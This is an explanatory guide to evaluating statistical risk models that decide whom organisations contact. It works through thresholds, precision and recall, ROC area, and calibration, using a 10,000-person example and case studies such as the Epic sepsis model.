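# How to evaluate a risk model that decides whom to contact

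## How a score becomes a list of people to contact

A risk model is a statistical program that uses each person's records to estimate how likely they are to have a bad outcome, such as a missed hospital scan, a return to jail or a sudden collapse on a ward. Hospitals, schools, local governments, charities and some AI companies use these models because their staff cannot attend to everyone. The model gives each person a numerical score, and the people with the highest scores go onto a contact list. Contact means whatever staff then do about a person on the list, such as a phone call, a visit, a message or a report to someone else.

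At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, a model rescores patients on intermediate-care wards every 20 minutes and automatically pages a nurse when a patient's risk of deteriorating within 12 hours passes a set level, according to DIHI, the university's health innovation institute. UNICEF's *Future ready and resilient* (2026) describes a national system in Malaysia that scores school students on seven indicators, including attendance and household income, and alerts teachers and counsellors to those at risk of dropping out. *From prediction to practice* (McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at the University Hospital of Zurich in which a staff member phoned patients whom a model had rated as likely to miss an MRI appointment.

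### The chain from data to outcome

These systems use data to score people, rank them by score and select those past a cutoff. The organisation then contacts the people selected, who may respond, and the contact may change their outcomes. Organisations tend to test only the early steps. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) observe in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that developers benchmark most such systems for predictive accuracy, but that accurate models sometimes fail to improve anyone's health, schooling or chances of a job.

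The data are mostly administrative records that an organisation already keeps. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in Johnson County, Kansas, that uses linked records from the jail, the police, the ambulance service, the health department and the mental health centre. The records must also show who had the outcome in the past, because the model learns from those people, and this can be hard to work out. The Zurich radiology system stored a log of status changes for each appointment, and McMahon and colleagues had to infer from it who had missed their appointments. Their first attempt agreed with hand-checked records only 59.0% of the time, but repeated corrections raised this to 99.7%.

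A score estimates the chance of one outcome, within one period, for members of one population. At Duke the period is 12 hours. In Johnson County, Kansas, the score estimates the chance that someone released in the past three years will be booked into jail again within a year. The choice of population matters as much as the choice of outcome. The Johnson County model scores about 27,000 people, but the outreach team considers only the about 8,000 who live in the county and have some record of mental health need.

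Software then sorts people from the highest score to the lowest, and everyone above a cutoff set by a rule goes on the contact list. *Predicting no-show appointments in a pediatric hospital in Chile using machine learning* describes an eight-week experiment in which the hospital did this every working day. The models ranked the next working day's appointments, and the call centre made its reminder calls before ten in the morning.

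The person contacted may not be the person at risk. At Duke Raleigh, a sister hospital, the nurse who receives a page reads the patient's chart, briefly assesses the patient at the bedside, and calls the rapid response team if the patient is getting worse. Schools have more options. In the Indian states covered by UNICEF's *Building a predictive early warning system for school dropout in India* (2026), a school may follow up with the family, offer remedial teaching, or refer the child to health, nutrition or child protection services. Two schools with identical lists can therefore respond quite differently.

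Many people who are contacted do not respond. The Zurich hospital phoned 274 patients, and 158 answered. Uptake is the chance that a contacted person responds or takes up the service. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, model the whole process as a funnel in which an alert only raises the chance that someone asks for a service, and some people who were not flagged ask for it anyway. They apply the model to settings such as cancer screening and reminders to students about renewing financial aid. Places are also limited, so a person can respond and still not get one.

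The final step is the outcome, such as whether a patient attends an appointment or a student graduates. The outcome goes into the records, along with some trace of who was contacted, and the next version of the model is trained on both.

### A fixed number of places or a fixed threshold

Staff can turn a ranking into a contact list by fixing the number of places. Johnson County's crisis team has staff time for 100 people a month, so its list has the 100 people with the highest scores, however high or low those scores are. The list leaves out some high-risk people in a month when there are more than 100 of them, and it may include people whose risk is fairly modest in a month when there are few.

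Alternatively, staff can set a threshold and list everyone whose score passes it, however many there are. The Duke alert works this way, and sent 3,966 notifications about 1,437 hospital stays between its launch in late May 2025 and mid-April 2026. Eleven hospitals in New Jersey use a similar rule. Their software recalculates scores every 15 minutes and alerts a rapid response team whenever a patient enters the highest-risk category, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*. After the hospitals introduced the software, along with staff training, the share of high-risk stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. Wards have good reason to avoid a quota, because it could leave out patients who deteriorate after it is filled.

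Liu and colleagues describe two ways to set a threshold. An organisation can base it on its resources, or it can weigh the consequences of a needless contact against those of missing someone. Organisations often base the threshold on resources even where the rule appears to be simply to contact everyone above a certain score. McMahon and colleagues used past predictions to choose a threshold that would produce about ten calls a week. *Mixed-methods evaluation of how a predictive model pilot intervention addresses patient non-attendance* describes an NHS trust in England that sorted its patients into low, medium and high risk, and chose the boundaries so that staff would see a suitable number of high-risk names. Duke Regional Hospital plans to set its own thresholds partly by how much work its nurses can handle. Schools in Wisconsin could move the statewide cut-off on a dropout score to suit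 local resources, according to *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, a guide from the state's education department.

A threshold chosen to match staff capacity can later select a different number of people. If staff instead contact the 100 people with the highest scores, only the order of the scores matters, so halving every score wouldn't change the list. With a fixed threshold, the size of the scores matters too, and if they run too high, the list will include more people than staff can contact.

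Thresholds also go out of date. The Zurich model relied heavily on whether an appointment had a recorded reason. Roughly 13–15% of appointments were labeled "none given" in 2015–2019, but only 5–6% were by the time of the trial. After a change like that, a threshold chosen from older scores may no longer produce the planned number of calls. The trial made 274 calls over nine months, or about seven a week instead of ten, though some of the shortfall may be because the researchers excluded days with holidays or short staffing.

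Duke instead limits the load by holding back further pages about the same patient for six hours after each notification. The pause was originally four hours, and the nursing team helped lengthen it.

The workload a list creates for each person also depends on how many people share it. Wadhwani AI, which built a dropout warning system for the Indian state of Gujarat, reports a list of roughly 167,000 students out of more than 10 million. That is very long for a state office, but it averages about three names per school across more than 50,000 schools.

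### A worked example with 10,000 people

In a simplified example, 1,000 of 10,000 people will have the outcome if nobody calls them. A model scores everyone, and a team has time to call 500. The table divides the people into five groups, from the highest scores to the lowest.

| Place in the ranking | People | True risk | Cases if nobody calls | Running total of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 500 | 500 | 40% | 200 | 200 |
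| Next 500 | 500 | 24% | 120 | 320 |
| Next 1,000 | 1,000 | 15% | 150 | 470 |
| Next 3,000 | 3,000 | 9% | 270 | 740 |
| Last 5,000 | 5,000 | 5.2% | 260 | 1,000 |

A group's true risk is the share of its members who will have the outcome if no one calls them. The team cannot know this in advance and has only the scores, which may not match the true risks.

That spread is plausible. When Rodolfa and colleagues tested the Kansas model on past data, 46% of the top-scoring twentieth had a new jail booking within a year, against 2% of the bottom twentieth. In the example, the last 5,000 people have 260 cases among them, more than the 200 in the top group. Each person's risk is small, but there are ten times as many people. No list of 500 will find more than a fraction of those 260 cases.

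With 500 places, the team would contact only the top group. A threshold of 20% would add the next 500 people, assuming that the scores are accurate and that everyone in a group has the group's average risk. The list would then have 1,000 names, but the team would have time to contact only 500 of them.

For the list of 500, everyone in the population falls into one of four cells:

| | Will have the outcome if nobody calls | Will not have the outcome | Total |
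|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 200 true cases | 300 false alarms | 500 |
| Not on the list | 800 missed cases | 8,700 others | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

A true case is a listed person who would have the outcome without contact. A false alarm is a listed person who would not have the outcome even without contact. A missed case is a person who has the outcome but was not on the list. Even a model that estimates every risk exactly will produce false alarms: if the top 500 people each have a true risk of 40%, about 300 of them will be false alarms.

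The base rate is the share of the whole population that will have the outcome if nobody makes contact. Here it is 1,000 out of 10,000, or 10%. Any list should contain a higher share of cases than this. Five hundred people chosen at random would include about 50 cases, while the model's list includes 200. Base rates can change over time, so a list that looks impressive against one year's rate may look ordinary against another's. Over seven years, 16.6% of the Zurich appointments ended in a no-show, but the rate varied between 12% and 22%.

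All four cells describe what would happen without contact, but contacting someone can hide that outcome. If a call persuades a patient to turn up, the hospital records an attended appointment, just as it would for a patient who would have come anyway. Rodolfa and colleagues therefore checked the model's predictions on new people by looking at a randomly chosen control group that did not receive the extra outreach.

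### Three questions about any list

Anyone evaluating a risk model that decides whom to contact has to ask whether the right people are on the list, how long the list should be, and whether contact helps the people on it.

The two-by-two table largely shows whether the list contains the right people, because it gives the number of true cases on the list and the number the list leaves out. Of the 100 people to whom Johnson County's model gave the highest scores in the last year of test data, 82 returned to jail within a year, 4.8 times the rate in the population as a whole.

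How far down the list to go depends on facts that the scores do not contain. Somebody has to weigh 300 needless calls against 800 people who needed a call and never got one, and the right balance will differ between a reminder about a scan and a visit from a crisis team. The choice also depends on staff time and how many people respond. A list of 500 makes sense for a team that can serve everyone who responds, but may be far too long for a team with 50 places.

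A high score does not mean that contact will help. Rodolfa and colleagues suspected that the people at greatest risk of jail might have needs too severe for outreach to make much difference, so they spread the contacts over high, middle and low scores and compared each group with similar people who got no extra outreach. In the same kind of comparison in Zurich, 21.9% of patients assigned to a call missed their appointments, against 22.0% of the control group. McMahon and colleagues attribute this result partly to changes in the data since they had trained the model, and partly to the 116 patients who never picked up the phone. By contrast, *Prediction without intervention*, a review of work on missed appointments, cites three trials of phone calls to patients picked out by a model, in which the typical risk of a no-show was 0.61 times the risk without a call.

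## Precision, recall and ranking quality at the top of the list

Finding out whether the right people are on a list is mostly a matter of counting. An evaluator takes a past period in which staff made no contact, ranks everyone by the score they had at its start, and counts how many people near the top went on to have the outcome. The top k are the k people with the highest scores, where k is usually the number of places. Four measures follow from the count:

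- Precision at k is the number of cases in the top k divided by k.
- Recall at k is the number of cases in the top k divided by the number of cases in the whole population.
- Lift at k is precision at k divided by the base rate. A lift of 4 means that the list has four times as many cases as a random list of the same length.
- People contacted per case found is k divided by the number of cases in the top k, or 1 divided by precision.

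For the example of 10,000 people with 1,000 cases, the measures come out like this:

| k | Cases in the top k | Precision | Recall | Lift | People contacted per case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 200 | 40% | 20% | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 320 | 32% | 32% | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 2,000 | 470 | 23.5% | 47% | 2.35 | 4.3 |
| 5,000 | 740 | 14.8% | 74% | 1.48 | 6.8 |

Precision falls as the list grows because the riskiest people come first, while recall can only rise. Both are calculated over the whole list, so they hide how few cases the last part of a long list adds. Going from 2,000 to 5,000 people adds 270 cases for 3,000 more contacts, or about 11 contacts per extra case, compared with 6.8 contacts per case over the whole list.

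The number of places on the list also limits recall. With 500 places and 1,000 cases, even a perfect ranking would reach only 50% recall, which makes the model's 20% look less weak.

For a fixed k, precision and recall always rank competing models in the same order, since both rise only when the top k contains more cases. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, show that net benefit, which also penalizes false alarms, gives the same order. A team still needs both precision and recall, because callers want to know what share of their calls will go to people who would otherwise have had the outcome, and their manager wants to know what share of all such people the list reaches.

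Accuracy, the share of people whom a model sorts correctly, is not very useful here. With the list of 500, the model sorts 8,900 people correctly (200 true cases and 8,700 others), or 89%, but contacting nobody would score 90%. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences and found that accuracy was still the most common measure at two of them.

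### The same model at a different base rate

With 500 places, the model's list takes in 20% of the cases and 3.33% of the non-cases (300 of 9,000). Suppose another town uses the same model and the same threshold, and both percentages hold there too, but the outcome is more common or rarer. If b is the base rate, then

precision = (0.20 × b) ÷ (0.20 × b + 0.0333 × (1 − b))

For a population of 10,000, that gives:

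| Base rate | People on the list | True cases | Precision | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 667 | 400 | 60% | 3.0 |
| 10% | 500 | 200 | 40% | 4.0 |
| 5% | 417 | 100 | 24% | 4.8 |
| 2% | 367 | 40 | 11% | 5.5 |

The model is equally good at telling cases from non-cases in all four rows, but precision changes with the base rate. Even ordinary variation has a large effect. A change as large as Zurich's, from 12% to 22%, would move the example's precision from 45% to 63%. Lift also depends on the base rate, but it falls as the base rate rises. Its maximum is 1 divided by the base rate, so it cannot exceed 5 where 20% of people have the outcome but could reach 50 where 2% do.

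### Ranking quality over the whole list

Evaluators often report the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve when a team must choose a model before it knows how many people it can contact. The curve plots recall against the share of all non-cases that are on the list, at every possible list length. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains that the area equals the chance that a randomly chosen case has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. An area of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an area of 1 means that every case ranks above every non-case.

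The example has 1,000 cases and 9,000 non-cases, which form 9 million pairs of one case and one non-case. If everyone in a risk group has the same score and a tie counts as half, the case ranks higher in 6.24 million pairs, so the area under the ROC curve is 0.69. A change in the base rate alone would not change the area, because it doesn't depend on how many cases and non-cases there are. But in 77% of the pairs neither person is in the top 500, so most of the area depends on people whom a team with 500 places will never call.

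A rival model could therefore have a larger area and still serve this team worse. Here both models rank the same 10,000 people:

| List length | Cases found, original model | Cases found, rival model |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 200 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 320 | 280 |
| 2,000 | 470 | 500 |
| 5,000 | 740 | 900 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| ROC area | 0.69 | 0.77 |

If cases are spread evenly within each group, the two curves cross at a list of about 1,570 people. The rival is much better at identifying people at low risk, with 100 cases in its bottom 5,000 against 260 for the original. A team with 500 places would find 50 fewer cases by picking the rival, which has the larger area, but an organisation sending 5,000 cheap text messages would find 160 more.

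Real models with a larger ROC area can find less fraud at the top of the list too. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer*, a report from the payments company Ant International, compared several fraud detectors on a synthetic set of card transactions made by IBM. PANTHER had a slightly larger ROC area than FATA-Trans (0.957 against 0.952), but the 0.5% of transactions it scored as riskiest contained only 32% of the fraud, compared with 47% for FATA-Trans. Ant's own model beat PRAGMA on ROC area and on recall in the top 0.5%, but found slightly less fraud in the top 0.1%.

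Average precision gives more weight to the top of the ranking. To calculate it, an evaluator goes down the ranking, notes the precision each time a case appears, and averages those values. In the example, the original model scores 0.220 and the rival 0.218, so the original's better ranking at the top just offsets the rival's advantage lower down. A random ranking would score about 0.10, the base rate.

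Average precision looks poor when an outcome is rare. Kavaklı and Tek (2026), in *ITU-DESC*, tested a dementia risk score on about 50,000 people in Britain, of whom about 2.3% developed the disease. The area under the ROC curve was 0.853, but average precision was only 0.138. A random ranking would have an average precision of about 0.023, one-sixth of that.

Statisticians disagree about whether to use average precision or the ROC area. Some recommend average precision for rare outcomes because they think the ROC area makes a model look better than it is. Van Calster and colleagues reply that the two measure different things. They argue that average precision has no clear interpretation, mixes ranking ability with the base rate, and leaves out the people a model correctly decides not to contact. They recommend the ROC area, but add that no value of it is high enough to show that a model is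 useful. The dispute hardly matters for a team that knows its number of places, because recall at that number directly measures what the team needs to know. A team that expects between 300 and 1,000 places can compare recall across that range.

### Ties, chance and repeated names

Several people may be tied at the point where the list ends, especially if the model adds up a few yes-or-no indicators or rounds its scores. Suppose 480 people in the example score above the tie, 60 people are tied, and 20 places remain. If 194 of the 480 and 18 of the 60 are cases, precision could be anywhere from 38.8% to 42.4%, depending on which 20 of the tied people are listed. The fair figure is the expected precision if those 20 are chosen at random. The expected number of cases is then 194 + (20 ÷ 60) × 18 = 200, which gives a precision of 40%.

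Sorting software often leaves people with tied scores in the order of the original file. If the test file lists cases first, the result will be 42.4%, and nobody may notice why. When staff use the list in practice, file order can favour people by surname or date of registration. Breaking ties at random avoids this, as does a rule fixed beforehand, such as taking the earliest appointment first.

On a short list, chance affects precision more than ties do. If precision among the top k people is p, the 95% interval is roughly p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ k). With precision of 40%, that is about 36% to 44% at k = 500. At k = 50 it is about 26% to 54%, which is too wide to distinguish a good model from a mediocre one. For the 100 highest-scoring people in Johnson County, 82 of whom returned to jail, the interval is about 74% to 90%.

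Two models' lists usually overlap, so any difference in their precision or recall comes from the names they don't share. Evaluators can account for this by bootstrapping, which means redrawing people at random from the test population, with replacement, and recalculating the difference between the models each time. About a thousand redraws show how much the difference varies by chance.

The same people tend to stay near the top of weekly lists, so precision depends on whether it is counted by places or by people. A team that calls 100 people a week for five weeks fills 500 places. Suppose 50 people appear on all five lists and 250 others appear once, and that 30 of the 50 regulars and 85 of the others are cases. Counted by places, precision is 235 out of 500, or 47%. Counted by people, it is 115 out of 300, or 38%. The first figure counts each regular five times, and a confidence interval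 based on 500 places will be too narrow. It is safer to count each person once, from their first appearance. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) adjusted their confidence intervals for patients who returned to the hospital.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large American health-records software company, released a model that repeatedly scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters from 2013 to 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

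In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published an outside validation, a test on patients whom the developer had not used. It covered 38,455 stays at the university's own hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019, with an alert at any score of 6 or more:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

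Precision was 12% and recall 33%. Staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they looked only at each patient's first alert. Lift was 1.8, which is low for a model that set off alerts for 18% of stays. Only 183 of the patients with an alert, or about one in 38, had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time.

The ROC area was 0.63, although Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated onset to when a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not the one that mattered to hospitals and patients. Other hospitals got similar results on average. *A Systematic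 Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies and found an area of 0.65, with very large differences between sites.

The test period ended in October 2019, and by April 2020 the hospital had paused the alerts because nurses were getting too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients fell by 35%. Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker. The study did not measure the alerts' accuracy, but anyone who had planned staffing from the 2019 figures would have expected far too few alerts.

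Many alerts also came too late to tell staff anything. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, studied 77,582 Michigan stays and found that in 85% of those with sepsis, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. They then recalculated the model's performance after leaving out progressively more of the late scores:

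| Scores included | ROC area | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only scores before staff had ordered a test or treatment, too | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

About 4.9% of stays involved sepsis, so a random list would have a precision of roughly 5%. The last row may somewhat understate the model's performance, because an order for a blood test does not prove that a doctor suspected sepsis. But *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports similar results from two Houston emergency departments. About 31% of the patients with an alert had sepsis at some point, but precision fell to 7.6% when the researchers counted only sepsis within a six-hour window, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

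Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, setting the threshold in each so that recall was 60%. Precision was 13% to 26%, against 7% to 14% for the first version. The ROC area was 0.82 to 0.92. It fell only slightly, to 0.80 to 0.90, when they counted only scores from before staff had acted, which is an improvement on the first version's late warnings. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

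The base rate also affected precision across the four health systems. The model ranked patients better at MetroHealth in Cleveland, with an area under the curve of 0.92, than at Oregon Health & Science University, with 0.85. But its precision was 20% in Cleveland and 26% in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

The base rate also depends on who counts as a case. Dutta and colleagues ran the second version at the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing staff the scores, and checked the scores against three standard definitions of sepsis. Under the definition Medicare uses for its quality measure, 1.2% of visits involved sepsis, the ROC area was 0.94 and average precision was 0.16. Under the definition the hospitals had used to train the model, 2.9% of visits involved sepsis, the ROC area was 0.89 and average precision was 0.24. The same scores therefore look better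 under the Medicare definition if judged by ROC area, but worse if judged by average precision.

The model rescores patients every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. In the four health systems, staff would have to assess four to eight patients to find one case of sepsis if they counted each patient once. If they counted every alert, and treated an alert as correct only when sepsis followed within 12 hours, they would have to assess 21 to 35 alerts to find one.

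Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version of a sepsis model, without local retraining, on 31,951 stays at hospitals near Boston. Precision was 14.5% and the ROC area 0.86 when counted by patient, but only 4% (24 false alerts for every true one) and 0.62 when counted by prediction. Counting by patient makes the model look better partly because patients without sepsis usually go home within hours, which leaves little time for a false alarm.

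Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour pause after each alert, the area under the curve fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest this was probably because patients who later developed sepsis had often set off a false alarm early in their stay, and the pause then silenced the alert that would have mattered. Duke's six-hour pause between pages could hide a warning in the same way, so a fair test of any system that pauses alerts has to include the pause.

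## Calibration: whether a score of 30% means 30 in 100

A model is calibrated if about 30 in 100 of the people it scores at 30% have the outcome, and if the same holds at other scores. Precision, recall and the ROC area don't measure this because they depend only on the order in which a model ranks people, so a model can rank people well and still be poorly calibrated. *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (2026) describes a model with a concordance index of 0.823 (a measure similar to the ROC area, for outcomes that take time to appear) that still systematically overstated users' chances of the outcome.

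### The worked example with inflated scores

Suppose a second model ranks the 10,000 people exactly as before but gives everyone too high a score:

| Place in the ranking | People | True risk | Inflated score | Cases expected from the scores | Cases observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 500 | 500 | 40% | 60% | 300 | 200 |
| Next 500 | 500 | 24% | 40% | 200 | 120 |
| Next 1,000 | 1,000 | 15% | 28% | 280 | 150 |
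| Next 3,000 | 3,000 | 9% | 18% | 540 | 270 |
| Last 5,000 | 5,000 | 5.2% | 11% | 550 | 260 |
| All | 10,000 | 10% | 18.7% | 1,870 | 1,000 |

A team with 500 places still calls the same 500 people and reaches the same 200 cases, so precision is still 40%. The ROC area is still 0.69. But the scores now add up to 1,870 expected cases instead of 1,000. A threshold of 20%, which selects 1,000 people when the scores are accurate, now selects 2,000. The extra 1,000 people have a true risk of 15%.

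A model can also be calibrated without being able to rank people by risk. Kerr (2022) gives the example of Huntington's disease in *Evaluation of Biomarkers and Risk Models*. A child of one parent with this inherited brain disease has a 50% chance of developing it. A model that gives every such child a score of 50% is calibrated but cannot tell any of them apart. A genetic test that gives 0% or 100% is calibrated and separates them perfectly. If a coin flip assigns each child 75% or 25%, the average score is correct, but the model isn't calibrated because half of the children in each group will develop the disease.

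### Levels of calibration

The coin flip passes the weakest test of calibration, which compares the average score with the base rate. Evaluators usually report this comparison as the ratio of observed to expected cases (O:E), where the expected number is the sum of everyone's scores. In the example the ratio is 1,000 ÷ 1,870, or 0.53. A ratio below 1 means the scores are too high. Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women and found a ratio of 1.23, or 23% more cancers than expected.

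A stricter test also asks whether the scores are spread out correctly. It works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the score. The evaluator fits a logistic regression that predicts the outcome from the log-odds of the score and reads off two numbers:

- The calibration intercept is the constant that would have to be added to everyone's log-odds to make the average right. The target is 0. In the example it is −0.80, which means that the odds are about 2.2 times too high.
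- The calibration slope is the factor by which the log-odds would have to be multiplied. The target is 1, and in the example it is about 1. A slope below 1 means that high scores are too high and low scores too low.

With a calibration slope of 0.63 and no other error, people scored 90% would have a true risk of about 80%, and people scored 10% about 20%. Overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in its training data, typically produces a slope below 1. Slopes vary widely between models built for the same task. *A hierarchical machine learning model for predicting self-harm and suicidal behaviour* tested four models on the same hospital patients and found slopes of 0.65, 1.03, 1.49 and 2.69.

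Reports disagree about what the sign of the calibration intercept means. Van Calster and colleagues take a positive value to mean that scores are too low, while *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* takes it to mean that they are too high. The ratio of observed to expected events (O:E) shows which meaning applies, because it is above 1 when scores are too low on average and below 1 when they are too high.

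A model can have a good calibration intercept and slope but still be wrong in part of the score range. The next level therefore requires predicted and observed risk to agree at every score, which is what people normally mean by "30 in 100". The strictest level requires the predicted risk to be correct for every combination of characteristics that the model uses. Van Calster and colleagues consider that practically unachievable, and evaluators approximate it by checking calibration within subgroups.

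### Calibration plots and calibration error

A calibration plot has the score on the horizontal axis and the observed share of cases on the vertical axis. Evaluators either group people by score, usually into five or ten groups of equal size, or draw a smooth curve. A calibrated model follows the diagonal. The inflated scores in the example give points at (60%, 40%), (40%, 24%) and so on, all below the diagonal.

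A calibration plot shows where a model's predictions are wrong, which no single number can do. *Broad external validation of a multivariable risk prediction model for gastrointestinal malignancy* tested a cancer model on patients with iron deficiency anaemia. The model was well calibrated up to a risk of about 17%, which covered 92% of patients, but a score of 30% corresponded to an observed risk of about 20%. The error affected only patients with high scores, who are the ones a short list would contain. It would do little harm if doctors treated everyone above 17.5% as very high risk, but a doctor who told a patient that the risk was 30% would be overstating it.

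Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a suggested minimum of 200 people with the outcome and 200 without for a reliable calibration curve. That takes about 2,000 people if the base rate is 10%, and about 10,000 if it is 2%. They also advise against the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, an older check that reduces the curve to a p-value. Kerr explains that a badly calibrated model can pass the test in a small sample, and a model with only a trivial error can fail it in a large one.

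Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the plot in one number. The evaluator sorts people into bins by score, takes the absolute gap between the average score and the observed share of cases in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of people in the bin. The inflated scores have an ECE of 0.087, or 8.7 percentage points.

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how people are grouped into bins. Suppose another model scores the top 500 people at 48% when 40% of them are cases, and the next 500 at 16% when 24% are. Its scores are exactly right for everyone else. With ten bins of 1,000 people, both groups fall into the same bin, where the average score and the observed share of cases are both 32%, so ECE is zero. With twenty bins of 500, ECE is 0.008. A team calling the top 500 would expect 240 cases and find 200.

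*Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that merging people into bins can hide true miscalibration but never add to it. Small bins can make even a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated, because chance creates gaps between the predicted and observed rates. In a bin of ten people who each have a 10% risk, the average gap is about 7 percentage points, while in a bin of 1,000 it is less than 1 point. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that this bias fades in large samples only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of people. It cites a proposal to make the number of bins proportional to the cube root of the sample size, so eight times as many people would get twice as many bins.

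Bins with equal numbers of people tend to give less biased results than bins of equal width, according to *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025). Equal-width bins do especially badly when scores cluster on a few values. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), a language model's stated confidence was mostly 90, 95 or 100 out of 100, and switching from 10 bins to 20 changed the expected calibration error by about 13%.

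Evaluators can check calibration without bins. *Nonparametric Assessment of the Calibration of Individualized Treatment Effects* describes a method that orders people from the lowest score to the highest and keeps a running total of outcome minus score, divided by the number of people. The total stays close to zero for a calibrated model but falls steadily to −0.087 for the inflated scores. The paper extends the method to estimates of how much a treatment helps each person.

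### When calibration matters

Calibration matters when an organisation uses a fixed threshold. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues describe a test of two British models of heart disease risk on 2 million patients. The ROC areas were almost identical, at 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for the NICE version of the Framingham model. But the Framingham model overstated risk. At the usual threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2.

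Only errors that move people across the threshold affect who is contacted. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* therefore defines calibration at a single value: a model is calibrated at 20% if 20% of the people it scores at 20% have the outcome. Miscalibration at the threshold lowers net benefit, which weighs true cases against false alarms. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) proves that if the scores are calibrated, the average risk of the people left off the list is below the threshold. If the scores are too low, that average can be far higher.

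Scores that staff read out to people must also be accurate. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues give the example of fertility treatment, where an inflated chance of a live birth gives couples false hope. Workload forecasts also depend on accurate scores. A manager who used the inflated scores to book follow-up appointments for the top 500 would prepare for 300 cases and see 200.

Comparisons across sites also depend on calibration. Suppose two towns share one team and one list, and scores are inflated only in the first town. A person there with a true risk of 15% and a score of 28% would be called before someone in the second town with an accurate score of 24%. Local differences make this kind of error likely. A model for coronary artery disease was developed at 18 centres where 31% of patients had the disease. It overstated risk in Innsbruck, even though 44% of patients there had the disease,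 and its calibration slope there was 0.63. Evaluators therefore cannot tell from the base rate alone whether a model will overstate or understate risk.

Miscalibration doesn't change whom a team contacts if the team takes a fixed number of people from the top of a single ranking and the miscalibration keeps everyone in the same order.

### Recalibration

Recalibration, which has three common methods, replaces each score with a corrected one and leaves the model unchanged. It requires scores and outcomes for people who were not in the training data and whose outcomes were not affected by contact. If data are scarce, analysts can split them into parts and correct each part with a rule fitted on the others, as *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) does.

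**Intercept update.** The analyst adds one constant to everyone's log-odds, chosen so that the expected number of cases equals the observed number. In the example the constant is −0.80, which divides the odds by about 2.2:

| Inflated score | Corrected score | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40.3% | 40% |
| 40% | 23.1% | 24% |
| 28% | 14.9% | 15% |
| 18% | 9.0% | 9% |
| 11% | 5.3% | 5.2% |

After the correction, a threshold of 20% selects the right 1,000 people again. The correction works this well because the example's scores all overstate the odds by nearly the same factor. The method needs little data because it estimates a single number. 100 cases are enough to estimate the overall rate to within about 20% of its value, and 400 cases to within about 10%.

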